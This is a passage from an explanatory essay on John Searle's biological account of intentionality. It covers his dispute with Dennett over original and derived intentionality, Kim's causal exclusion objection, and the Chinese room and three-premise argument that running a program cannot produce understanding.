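# Searle's biological account of intentionality and the dispute over whether machines can have minds

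## What is intentionality, and what do Searle and Dennett disagree about?

Intentionality is the feature by which a mental state, a word or a picture is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, a shopping list is about the things somebody plans to buy, and a map of Paris is about Paris. Most things lack this feature. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of icebergs, which are not about anything, though beliefs can be about them.

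The American philosophers John Searle (1932–2025) and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued for decades over where intentionality comes from and whether a computer could have it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that a computer can't have thoughts about anything just by running a program. He developed a wider theory of the mind in *Intentionality* (1983) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Dennett set out his theory in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and used it to argue against Searle and his allies in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988).

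Intentionality is the property of being about something, though the word suggests doing things on purpose. An intention to go to the shop has intentionality, but so do the belief that the shop is shut and the fear that it has run out of chocolate. Jafarov (2019) notes in *Intentionality and Perception* that Searle gave the technical word a capital I in 1983 to keep readers from confusing it with intending. Searle also gave a rough test for which mental states have intentionality. If a person reports a belief, one can always ask what the person believes, and "nothing, I just have a belief" is no answer. But a person who reports feeling nervous may properly reply that the nervousness isn't about anything. What a state represents, such as that it is raining, is called its content.

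### Brentano's thesis and the substitution test

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He took it from medieval thinkers, whose term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. He claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. Dennett and Haugeland explain the consequence that made this thesis famous: if no physical thing can be about anything, then mental phenomena cannot be physical, and the mind cannot be the brain.

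The relation between a thought and its object struck Brentano as odd. A person can want a two-ton diamond, to take an example from Dennett and Haugeland, even if there has never been one, whereas a person can only sit on a chair that exists. The thing wanted can't be the idea of a diamond in the person's head, because the person already has that idea.

The relation also depends on how one describes the object. Philosophers test for this by replacing one description with another of the same object and checking whether the sentence stays true. The standard example comes from Bertrand Russell's article "On Denoting" (1905). Walter Scott published the novel *Waverley* anonymously, and George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author. He was, so "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" refer to the same man. But if we replace the second with the first, as Bergmann does in *Descriptions in Nonextensional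 Contexts*, we get the claim that George IV wished to know whether Scott was Scott, which is presumably false. An ordinary relation such as dining with someone passes the test. If the king dined with Scott, then he dined with the author of *Waverley*, whether or not he knew that Scott wrote it.

The test is to swap two expressions for the same thing and see whether a true sentence can become false. Logicians call a sentence "intensional", with an s, if it can. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, proposed this in 1957 as one of three marks of sentences that report mental states. The mark is helpful but makes a poor definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives examples of mental reports that lack it and of other sentences that have it. Seeing is surely of something, but anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Ajar, since they were the same man,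 so the swap leaves the report true. Statements about what is necessary can be intensional even though they don't report anyone's state of mind. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets, which is eight, is not necessarily greater than seven, because there might have been six.

Searle and Dennett disagree about intentionality, but neither accepted Brentano's conclusion that the mind is non-physical. Searle calls intentionality a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis. Dennett was also a materialist.

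### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Maps and sentences look like counterexamples to Brentano, since they are paper and ink but are about things. The common answer is that their intentionality comes from the people who use them. On this view, the written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. If there had never been anyone to use the marks, they would be about nothing. Philosophers call this kind of intentionality derived. Original intentionality does not come from the intentionality of anything else, and the natural candidates for it are the thoughts of the people who use the language.

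Searle added a third heading, and he explained all three with sentences about thirst, which Jafarov reproduces:

- "I am now thirsty", when a thirsty person says it, reports a desire to drink. The desire is about drinking, whether or not anybody interprets it that way, so it has original intentionality.
- The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty. It really does mean that, but only because French speakers use it so. Its intentionality is derived.
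- "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech for a dry lawn's capacity to soak up water. The lawn wants nothing. Searle calls this as-if intentionality.

The last label is a little unfortunate, because for Searle as-if intentionality is no intentionality at all, not even a weak or early form of it. The French sentence literally has a meaning, though a derived one, whereas the lawn has no desires.

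A computer can illustrate both derived and as-if intentionality. Suppose somebody types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the machine prints "4". The printed numeral has derived intentionality because people use that shape for the number four. If the user then says that the machine knows arithmetic, Searle considers this as-if talk, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He suggests that people talk this way about tools because tools are extensions of human purposes.

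Searle usually wrote "intrinsic" where Dennett and others wrote "original". "Original" means only that the aboutness is not borrowed, while "intrinsic" suggests that the thing has it independently of its surroundings. A state might conceivably have one property without the other, and Dennett himself asks whether they are the same. The difference doesn't affect most of the dispute, so the two words can be used interchangeably except where it matters.

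### Programs, functionalism and strong AI

A program is a set of rules for turning some symbols into others based only on their shapes. For example, a program with two rules can add two numbers written as rows of strokes with a cross between them, such as // + /// for two plus three. The first rule is to replace the cross with a stroke, and the second is to erase the last stroke in the row. This leaves /////. Someone who had never heard of numbers could follow both rules and get every sum right.

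The shapes and the rules for handling them are the program's syntax. The fact that five strokes stand for the number five belongs to semantics and is not part of either rule. When Searle calls symbols "formal", he means only that one can identify them "entirely by their shapes". An electronic computer uses voltages in place of strokes on paper.

Because the rules depend only on shapes, it doesn't matter what the shapes are made of. Someone could add with pebbles in a row as well as with chalk marks, and the same holds for larger programs. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle adds that one could also be built from water pipes or wind machines. Such a computer would be extremely slow, but with enough material and time it could go through the same steps as an electronic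 one.

Functionalists similarly define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, rather than by the material that plays the role. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, whatever state is normally produced by seeing rain and leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. In humans, some pattern of neural activity plays this role. On this view, if a pattern in silicon played the same role, the silicon would hold the same belief.

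Functionalism applies to computer programs only with the further assumption that a program can capture the causal roles that make up a mind. If it can, any hardware running the right program would produce those roles and so have a mind. Searle sums up this view in the equation "mind is to brain as program is to hardware." He tends to equate functionalism with this view too quickly. A functionalist could hold that the role of a belief about rain includes actual interaction with rain, which a program doesn't have merely by running.

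Searle distinguished what he called "strong AI" from "weak AI". Weak AI treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, one that helps researchers state hypotheses exactly and test them. Searle had no objection to it. Strong AI claims that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that the program therefore explains human cognition. Searle thought researchers held this view, since the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was the same as the human kind.

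Many people now use "strong AI" to mean a machine that can do whatever a human can do. Searle uses it for the thesis that running the right program is enough to give a machine a mind. That thesis could be false even if a machine outperformed every human at every task, and a program with modest abilities could be enough to make it true.

### The dispute in three claims

With these terms the disagreement comes down to three claims.

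1. People have original intentionality.
2. Running a program cannot give a thing original intentionality.
3. The difference between original intentionality and the other two sorts is a real one. It is a fact about the thing itself, and it does not wait on how anyone chooses to interpret the thing.

Searle affirms all three. Dennett rejects the first and the third.

Searle argues that nothing can think solely because it runs the right program. He bases this on his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which a man follows a program for answering questions in Chinese but understands no Chinese. The conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Searle considers it obvious that a machine could think, since human beings are machines that do. He also leaves open that something made of quite different material might think, provided it had the brain's power to produce thought.

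Dennett need not dispute that denial as stated above, because he thinks nothing gives anything original intentionality. He disputes how Searle uses it. If people also lack original intentionality, then lacking it does not count against a computer. Dennett describes the opposing doctrine as the belief that human beings are "Unmeant Meaners", on the model of Aristotle's unmoved mover, and writes that he never believed in it.

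Dennett accepted that people have beliefs and desires, such as believing that it is raining or wanting chocolate. One can predict much of what people do by treating them as rational agents with such beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. But he denied that the aboutness of those beliefs is different in origin from that of a map.

Searle thought it absurd to deny that real intentionality differs from as-if intentionality. The line between the mental and the non-mental "cannot be just in the eye of the beholder", he wrote in 1980, or anyone could count hurricanes as having minds and people as not. He later argued that everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing a goal, and anyone who drops the distinction has made the whole universe mental. Jafarov finds this unfair to Dennett, and it does seem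 to be. Dennett had his own reason for not attributing beliefs to a lectern, which is that physics already predicts what it will do and talk of its beliefs adds nothing.

Dennett does not accept a sharp break between as-if and real intentionality. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) complains that Searle has to put up "an absolute barrier" between the two, so that no amount of as-if intentionality ever amounts to the real thing.

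Dennett's two rejections are in some tension, because claiming that human thoughts have only derived intentionality uses the distinction he wants to give up. The best reading is probably that he keeps the word "derived" to say that thoughts get their content in the same general way as artifacts do, and denies that there is any further category for thoughts to belong to.

Other philosophers also took sides, though they did not divide neatly by how optimistic they were about computers. Dennett recalls that in 1985 he brought up a vending machine that accepts a fake coin as a simple case of misrepresentation. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation, told him the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. By Dennett's count, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke also sided with Searle, while W. V. O. Quine,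 Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, Ruth Millikan and nearly everyone in AI sided with Dennett. As Fodor's position shows, a philosopher can accept that people have original intentionality and still think that the mind works a good deal like a computer.

In Dennett and Haugeland, Dennett illustrates his position with a shopping list. Everyone agrees that the ink on a written list has derived intentionality. If the shopper memorizes the items instead, Dennett argues, whatever in the brain stores them has exactly the same status as the ink. Searle has to answer that the memory would still be about milk and eggs if no one had ever interpreted the shopper's brain, whereas the ink would be about nothing if no one had ever written or read it.

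## What does Searle think an intentional state is, and how does a brain produce one?

If the shopper's memory needs no interpreter, Searle has to explain what makes a state about something and how a brain can have such a state on its own. He explains the first at length in *Intentionality* and covers the second in a short closing chapter.

### Mode, content and direction of fit

Searle separates the content of an intentional state from its psychological mode, which is the kind of state it is (believing, fearing, wanting). If one person believes that it will rain tomorrow and another fears that it will, their states have the same content but different modes. Searle writes a state as S(r), where S is the mode and r is the "representative content", so the belief is Bel(it will rain) and the fear is Fear(it will rain). The content is usually a whole proposition, something that could be true or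 false. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of university course notes on Searle's theory, gives Hate(Harry) as an exception.

The content of an intentional state is not the same as its object. Jafarov imagines someone who thinks that his laptop is on the table and also that his lovely gadget is on the table. The gadget is the laptop, so both thoughts are about the same object, but they are different thoughts because their contents differ. This distinction also removes some of the oddness that Brentano saw in wanting something that doesn't exist. Someone can want a two-ton diamond even if there isn't one, because the desire only needs a content that describes it.

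The content determines the state's conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever must be the case for the state to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled and an intention if the person carries it out. When Searle calls a belief a representation, he means only that it has a mode and a content that work this way. He does not mean that the head contains a picture, or a sentence that somebody has to read.

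States also differ in what has to change when they fail. Searle took this idea from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective's list is wrong, and he can correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine". The same change wouldn't correct the shopper's mistake, which is in what he did.

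Beliefs, like the detective's list, are supposed to match the world, so Searle gives them a mind-to-world direction of fit. If they turn out wrong, he writes, "it is my beliefs and not the world which is at fault". Desires and intentions, like the shopper's list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit. Someone who wants butter and has none can't correct the mismatch by deciding that the desire was mistaken.

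### Believing, wanting and intending to raise an arm

Suppose Maria is at a meeting that will soon vote by a show of hands. She believes that she will raise her arm when the chair calls the vote, wants to raise it, and intends to. The three states seem at first to share one content, that she raises her arm at that moment, and to differ only in mode. But then she forgets about the vote. When the chair calls it, she happens to see a friend at the door and raises her arm to wave.

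| Maria's state | What it takes to succeed | Direction of fit | If she raises her arm only to wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | She raises her arm, for whatever reason | Mind-to-world | True |
| Desire | She raises her arm, for whatever reason | World-to-mind | Fulfilled |
| Intention | She raises her arm because of this intention | World-to-mind | Not carried out |

Maria's belief and desire are satisfied if the event happens, whatever causes it. Her intention is satisfied only if it causes the event, because to intend something is to be set on doing it, and Maria got the result by luck, without doing what she was set on doing. Searle includes this requirement in the intention's content, so that content is longer than the content of the belief or the desire. Maria intends that she raise her arm and that this very intention cause her to raise it. Searle calls such states causally self-referential.

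Causing the right movement isn't quite enough, however. Imagine that the thought of voting against her boss makes Maria so nervous that her arm jerks upward. Her intention caused her arm to rise, but she didn't raise it. Searle can explain this case because he distinguishes two kinds of intention. A prior intention is the plan she forms beforehand. An intention in action is the part of the action that accompanies the movement, and the course notes suggest "trying" as the nearest ordinary word for it. In a normal action the prior intention causes the intention in action, which causes the arm to go up. The nervous Maria never tried to raise her arm, so there was no action. (This doesn't deal with every such case, since an attempt might also produce the right movement by a fluke.)

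Perception has the same structure in reverse. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which someone is looking at an object when a mirror slides into place and reflects a second object that looks just like it. The experience doesn't change, but the person no longer sees the first object, because that object no longer causes the experience. Searle concludes that when someone sees a yellow station wagon, the content of the experience is that a yellow station wagon is there and that its presence is causing this very experience.

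According to Jafarov, many philosophers would object that people don't notice any such causal claim when they look at a car. Searle replies that he is analyzing the conditions under which the experience succeeds, and that introspection needn't reveal all of them. This seems a fair defense of the causal condition, but Grice's example shows only that seeing a thing requires the thing to cause the experience. Showing that the experience also represents this causal link takes a further argument.

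Some states have no obvious direction of fit. If Maria is sorry that she stepped on someone's foot, her sorrow is neither true or false, like a belief, nor fulfilled or unfulfilled, like a desire. Searle suggests that such states contain beliefs and desires that do have directions of fit. Being sorry involves believing that she stepped on the foot and wishing that she hadn't, which he writes as Sorry(p) → Bel(p) & Des(~p). This analysis works well for sorrow and pleasure but, as Jafarov argues, badly for imagination, because a person can imagine a thing without having any belief or desire about it. Assuming a hypothesis for the sake of argument is another awkward case, since a scientist who does this has made no mistake if the hypothesis is false. Searle's theory works best for belief, desire, intention and perception, and it probably doesn't define intentionality in general.

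This structure is also of limited use in settling the dispute with Dennett. The shopping list in Anscombe's story is ink on paper, yet it has a content, conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit. Original and derived intentionality therefore share these features, and the difference between them must lie in how a state comes to have them.

### The Network and the Background

An intentional state determines its conditions of satisfaction only together with the other intentional states it depends on, which Searle calls the Network. His example is a man who intends to run for president of the United States. The man can't have this intention unless he also believes, among other things, that the country is a republic and that candidates compete for votes in its elections.

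Anyone who tries to list the whole Network soon reaches items that are odd to call beliefs. The candidate takes for granted that elections happen near the surface of the earth and that the floor will hold him when he walks on stage, but he has probably never thought about either. Searle thinks the Network rests on a layer of abilities, habits and ways of coping with things, which he calls the Background. These capacities allow other states to be about things, though they aren't about anything themselves.

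One argument for the Background starts from the literal meaning of words. A person can open a door, a book or a wound, and "open" seems to have the same meaning each time, but someone who tried to open a book with a scalpel would have misunderstood the request. An added instruction about how to open books might prevent the mistake, but the person would have to apply it correctly, and any instruction for applying it would raise the same problem. The series has to end in something the person can do without further instructions.

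Physical skills support the same conclusion. A beginning skier may follow the instruction to put weight on the downhill ski. Searle thinks an expert no longer needs this rule, because practice has taught the body what to do. He finds this more plausible than the usual view that the expert has absorbed the rule and now follows it unconsciously and very fast.

The regress argument is strong, but it shows only that using representations depends on something other than more representations. It doesn't show that this something must be biological. A computer also avoids the regress, because its processor carries out basic instructions without needing further instructions to interpret them.

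Searle also puts the Network and the Background inside the head. He says that each person is in effect a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull, and that a brain artificially given the same inputs could have all the same thoughts. Maria's belief about the vote depends on many other things, but he can still call it "intrinsic" because, on his view, those things are all about Maria and none of them is an interpreter. Philosophers who think that a thought about water depends partly on actual contact with water would reject the claim that it depends only on what is inside the head. They could still agree with him that the thought's aboutness does not derive from anyone else's.

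### How speech gets its meaning from the mind

Searle began as a philosopher of language, and his first book, *Speech Acts* (1969), was about what people do with words when they state, promise or order something. According to its publisher's summary, Searle (1983) provides the foundation for this earlier work, on the assumption that the philosophy of language is a branch of the philosophy of mind.

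Suppose Maria is learning English and practices saying "It is raining" on a sunny day. She intends to produce those sounds, and if she pronounces them properly, she has done all she intended. Later a friend asks whether to take an umbrella, and Maria says "It is raining" and means it. She again intends to produce the sounds, but she also intends them to have their own condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining. She can now fail either by mispronouncing the words or by saying them perfectly when it isn't raining.

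This is what Searle means by defining meaning as the imposition of "conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction". The utterance satisfies Maria's intention to speak, and she gives it a further condition of satisfaction. She doesn't have to invent a code to do so, because English already has a conventional use for these words. But the convention exists only because people have used the words with such intentions, so the sentence's intentionality remains derived.

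Different kinds of speech act express different mental states. A statement expresses a belief and, like a belief, is supposed to match the world. A promise expresses an intention and an order expresses a desire, and in both cases the world is supposed to change to match the words. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John* (1998), Searle holds that a speech act gets its conditions of satisfaction from the mental state it expresses.

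Searle takes his account of mental states from his earlier account of speech and then explains speech by mental states, which may seem circular. Klawitter, in *Intentionality of perception*, reports that Searle starts with language only because it makes the theory easier to teach, and that he thinks speech logically depends on mental states. That removes the circle but doesn't show that he has the dependence right, because a parallel between speech and mental states fits either order. A better reason is that babies and animals seem to want things without having any language. This is convincing for thirst but much less so for the intention to run for president, because it is hard to imagine anyone having that intention without words.

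### Biological naturalism

Searle keeps this analysis separate from the question of what mental states are made of. One can say what a belief is by describing its content, conditions of satisfaction and direction of fit, just as one can say what a promise is without mentioning vocal cords. He takes up the brain in the *Epilogue* (1983) to *Intentionality*, where he first insists that beliefs, pains and desires really exist and cannot be reduced to something else or defined away. He also rejects the view that correctly attributing intentionality is just a matter of predicting well from what Dennett calls an "intentional stance".

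Searle's own view, biological naturalism, is that lower-level processes in the brain cause mental states, and that these states are themselves higher-level features of the brain. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he says that the lower-level processes are, as far as anyone knows, neurons firing at varying rates in different arrangements. Mental states in turn cause other things, such as an arm going up.

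Searle holds that an intentional state can be both an effect of the brain's activity and a feature of the brain, and he uses water to explain how. No single molecule of water is liquid. When a great many molecules slide past one another in a certain way, the water as a whole is liquid, and when they settle into a lattice, it is solid. The behavior of the molecules explains the liquidity, but the liquidity is "not an extra juice squirted out by the H2O molecules", as Searle puts it in a talk, *Our shared condition*. Likewise, no single neuron believes that it is raining, but the brain as a whole can be in that state because of what its neurons are doing.

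In the epilogue, Searle calls mental states "as real as lactation, photosynthesis, mitosis, or digestion". No one thinks biologists must either call digestion unreal or place it in a non-physical realm. Searle thinks philosophers have forced this choice on the mind only because they inherited a vocabulary in which "mental" means "not physical". Unlike mammary glands, a computer model of lactation doesn't produce milk, so the comparison also suggests that having a mind depends on what a thing's parts can actually do.

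These comparisons show that a whole system can have a real, natural feature that none of its parts has, but not that intentionality is such a feature. Unlike a belief, liquidity isn't about anything and can't be true or false. Jafarov complains that Searle never adequately explains how one state can be a biological feature of the brain and also have logical properties such as conditions of satisfaction. This is a serious gap. Physicists can explain why a certain motion of molecules amounts to liquidity, but Searle doesn't explain why a certain pattern of neuron firing amounts to a belief about rain rather than a belief about snow, or no belief at all.

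### Kim's objection: what is left for the mind to do?

We would ordinarily say that Maria raised her arm to vote because she wanted the motion to pass. A neuroscientist with unlimited knowledge could instead explain how neurons fired, signals went down her arm and her muscles contracted. If that explanation is complete, the neural events were enough to raise her arm, and it isn't clear what her desire contributed.

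The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this problem famous and raised it against Searle in a 1995 article, later published in Portuguese as *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (2014). Kim starts with a mental event M that causes another mental event M*. For example, Maria's wish that a motion pass might cause her decision to vote for it. But Searle holds that brain processes cause every mental event, so some brain process B* is also sufficient to cause her decision. The decision then has two sufficient causes, M and B*. The same reasoning applies to every mental event with a mental cause, so each is like the death of a man whom two assassins happen to shoot at the same instant.

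A similar problem arises when the effect is physical. If Maria's desire makes a difference to her muscles that the neurons don't already make, a complete biology would have to include desires as additional causes. If the desire makes no such difference, it seems to have no effect on her muscles. Philosophers call the view that mental states have no physical effects epiphenomenalism, and Searle rejects it.

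Kim asks how all the causal relations that Searle asserts can hold at once, though he doesn't deny that we can explain the same event at several levels. He also doubts that the relation between neurons and mental states is causation. Causes normally come before their effects and work through some mechanism, so one can often step in and stop the effect. None of this makes sense for molecules and liquidity. One can't let the molecules slide past one another and then step in to prevent the water from being liquid.

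Searle's fullest answer is in a 2002 paper on why he is not a property dualist, someone who thinks the brain has non-physical properties as well as physical ones. The Portuguese translation, *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades* (2014), asks the reader to consider a piston in a car engine. The piston's solidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, but no one concludes that the solidity does nothing, and Searle suggests that anyone tempted to think so try making a piston out of butter. Nor does anyone count the solidity and the molecules as two separate causes of the engine's running, because they are one cause described in two ways. Searle says the same about conscious states and neurons, and adds that if the mind faced Kim's problem, so would earthquakes, digestion and nearly everything else that people cite as a cause.

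This answer works for pistons because a piston's solidity is nothing more than its molecules holding together in a certain way, so a complete description of the molecules would leave nothing out. Searle denies that this is true of consciousness. In the same paper he says that consciousness exists only as experienced by some person or animal, and that a complete description of the brain from the outside would not describe it. He calls consciousness causally reducible to brain processes but not "ontologically" reducible, meaning that the brain fully explains it but it isn't simply the same thing as neurons firing.

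He needs both claims, but they are hard to reconcile. If Maria's conscious desire just is the neural event under another description, there is only one cause and Kim's problem goes away, but it is hard to see how the neural event could also cause the desire, since nothing causes itself. If the desire is something more, there are again two candidate causes of the same movement. Searle could say that there is a single event with both neural and experienced features. We could then ask which features moved the arm, and his own statement that consciousness adds no causal power suggests that only the neural ones did. *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid* (2019), published in the philosophy journal *Disputatio*, concludes that his view hardly differs from a property dualism in which the mind causes nothing. Kim likewise thinks that anyone who denies reduction is a property dualist.

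So the answer isn't enough. Searle could fix it by giving up the claim that mental states are irreducible, but he considered that claim obvious. Whether this would be easier for intentionality than for consciousness depends on how closely the two are connected, and Searle connects them very closely.

The causal exclusion objection doesn't favor Searle's opponents in the dispute about computers, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes it as the main argument against every view that treats mental causes as distinct from physical ones but dependent on them. Kim thinks functionalism has much the same problem. If a belief is a role that neurons or silicon can play, one can ask what the role causes that the neurons or silicon don't.

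### The missing mechanism

The other common complaint is that Searle says brains cause minds but never says how. He admits in the 2002 paper that we don't really understand how brain processes cause consciousness, and he claims to have solved only the philosophical part of the problem, leaving the rest to neurobiology. In *El embrollo causal del naturalismo biológico*, Arias Domínguez argues that the difficulty goes deeper than missing details, because biological naturalism depends on the notion of causation and Searle relies on what sounds intuitively plausible instead of engaging with the scientific and philosophical work on the subject.

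It is reasonable to believe that brains produce minds even if no one knows how. Doctors knew for about seventy years that aspirin relieved pain before anyone discovered how it did so. The evidence that brains produce minds is similar, since anesthetics remove consciousness and strokes can destroy particular mental abilities.

Searle doesn't identify which features of the brain produce intentionality, and this matters more when he turns to things other than brains. Someone who knows that aspirin works but not how can't say which other pills would work too. Similarly, without knowing which features matter, we can't use biological naturalism to rule out intentionality in a computer. Perhaps the chemistry of neurons is essential, or perhaps only the pattern of their activity matters, and a program could reproduce that pattern. Biological naturalism also leaves open whether "causal powers" refers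 to anything testable.

In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle treats it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. He adds that any other mechanism would need causal powers equal to the brain's to produce it. He calls this second point trivial, and it is, because it says only that whatever produces intentionality must be able to produce it. Searle does not try to rule out programs on these grounds alone. He also relies on the premise that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, which needed its own argument.

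## Why does Searle say that running a program cannot produce understanding?

Searle argues for this premise with the Chinese room, in which he imagines running a program himself. If running the program produces understanding, he should end up understanding too.

### The thought experiment

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, readers answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. In another story the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers conclude that he ate it. They can infer this because they know how people behave in restaurants. Schank's programs contained similar information and gave similar answers.

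Searle then imagines that he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols:

1. The first batch is a large amount of Chinese writing, which the people outside call the "script". It contains the background information about restaurants.
2. The second batch, which they call the "story", comes with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first.
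3. The third batch, which they call the "questions", comes with more English rules. These tell Searle which symbols to hand back.

Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, so he can follow them without knowing that he is answering questions.

*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gives a simpler version of the story, in which Searle has only baskets of symbols and a rule book. Someone hands in symbols that mean "What is your favorite color?" He looks up the shapes in the rule book and hands back symbols that mean his favorite is blue but he also likes green a lot. He has no idea that the conversation is about colors.

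In both versions, Searle becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's. In the original version, the people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as well as any other native English speaker would. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but he answers the English questions by understanding the stories and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

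A person can carry out a program in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that a person who didn't know how to play chess could follow to produce chess moves. Searle added the question of what the person understands.

### What Searle infers and what he grants

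Searle considers it obvious that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. Schank's computer has only what he has in the room, the symbols and the program, so the program doesn't make the computer understand either. Searle thinks the same holds for any other program, because a person could follow its rules without knowing what the symbols meant. He draws the same conclusion about intentionality in general, writing in the abstract of his 1980 article that a human being could run the program and still lack "the relevant intentionality".

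Searle also infers, more cautiously, that Schank's program doesn't explain how people understand stories. He thinks the Chinese room shows that a program is not enough for understanding, but he admits he hasn't shown that a program plays no part in his understanding of English. He says only that no one has given any reason to believe it does.

Searle grants that the man in the room passes the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge can't distinguish its replies from a person's. So better performance alone, such as that of recent language models, can't refute the argument. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle went further and accepted that a robot controlled by a system of beer cans could in principle behave exactly like a human being. He thought it might still have no mental states, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the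 same train at the same speed by different means.

Searle also agrees with critics who say that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well and German still less, but Chinese not at all. His argument depends only on the clear cases at either end. Some commentators pointed out that the symbols in the room have meanings because they are Chinese writing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that those meanings are observer-relative, meaning that they depend on the Chinese speakers outside. This seems right, and it is why the man can handle meaningful symbols without understanding any of them.

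Strong AI implies that the right program always produces a mind, so a single case in which the program runs without producing understanding would refute it. Searle does not make the stronger claim to have proved that programmed computers have no thoughts.

### The three-premise argument

Searle later put the argument in a more general form, which no longer mentions Chinese. In the 1990 article it has three premises, which he calls axioms:

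1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.

He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

The argument is valid on a natural reading. Suppose running some program were enough to give a thing a mind. Anything with a mind has states with contents, so running the program would be enough for contents. But running a program is just a matter of syntax, according to the first premise, so syntax would be enough for contents, which contradicts the third premise. The argument assumes that the second premise covers all minds and not only human ones, which few people would dispute. It also assumes that "syntax" means the same thing in the first and third premises.

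The second premise is the easiest to accept, since people obviously think about elections, hamburgers and many other things. It becomes controversial if "contents" must have original intentionality, which Dennett denies that anyone has. Searle concluded in 1982 that Dennett could not accept mental contents "literally construed".

#### Is a running program only syntax?

Many critics have replied to the first premise by arguing that a program is very different from a computer running it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dennett's remark that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even simple addition. A running computer is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages. Dennett argued similarly in The New York Review of Books that a computer running an oil refinery really controls it rather than simulating control.

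The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated the point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd. The argument fails because a recipe on a page is only a string of symbols, while carrying it out is a physical process of mixing and baking that has its own effects.

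Searle agrees that any actual computer has physical powers, and notes that his own gives off heat and a humming noise. He allows that a computer could perhaps even give off consciousness, though he considers this scientifically out of the question. But defenders of strong AI can't appeal to such effects, because they say the hardware doesn't matter. They need something that every machine running the program has in common. Searle thinks this is only the program itself, and that symbols, as symbols, have no power except to cause the next step when the machine runs.

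A running program has a causal structure as well as a syntax. When a machine runs a program, its physical states cause one another in a certain pattern, and different inputs would have led to different states. A silicon chip and a set of water pipes that run the same program share this pattern. Functionalists think that the right causal pattern makes something a mind. Searle thinks no such pattern is enough, and he may be right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that programmers define programs by their syntax.

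The parody doesn't show that the pattern is enough, either. A shortbread recipe requires flour and butter, and a baker who followed the steps with sand would not get shortbread, but a program doesn't require any particular material. Searle is right that the material matters if understanding is like crumbliness, but the right organization may be enough if understanding is more like keeping time, which a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both do. The first premise is therefore true of programs, but it doesn't settle what happens when a machine runs one.

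#### Is syntax insufficient for semantics?

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. But these are two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Being square isn't the same as having four sides, yet it is sufficient for having four sides. We can define syntax and semantics as different, but no definition can settle whether a system with the right syntax will also have semantics.

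Searle has another argument for the premise. Suppose the man decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle says that nothing about the symbols could favor one interpretation over the others. If so, the shapes and the rules don't determine what the symbols are about.

This is a good argument against the view that meaning depends on shapes and rules alone. It would be better if Searle showed that the chess interpretation works for a long conversation about hamburgers, instead of just saying that the number of interpretations is unlimited. The argument is also compatible with the view that something besides syntax, such as a causal connection to actual hamburgers, determines which interpretation is right. Someone who holds this view accepts the third premise but denies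 that it rules out minds in computers with such connections.

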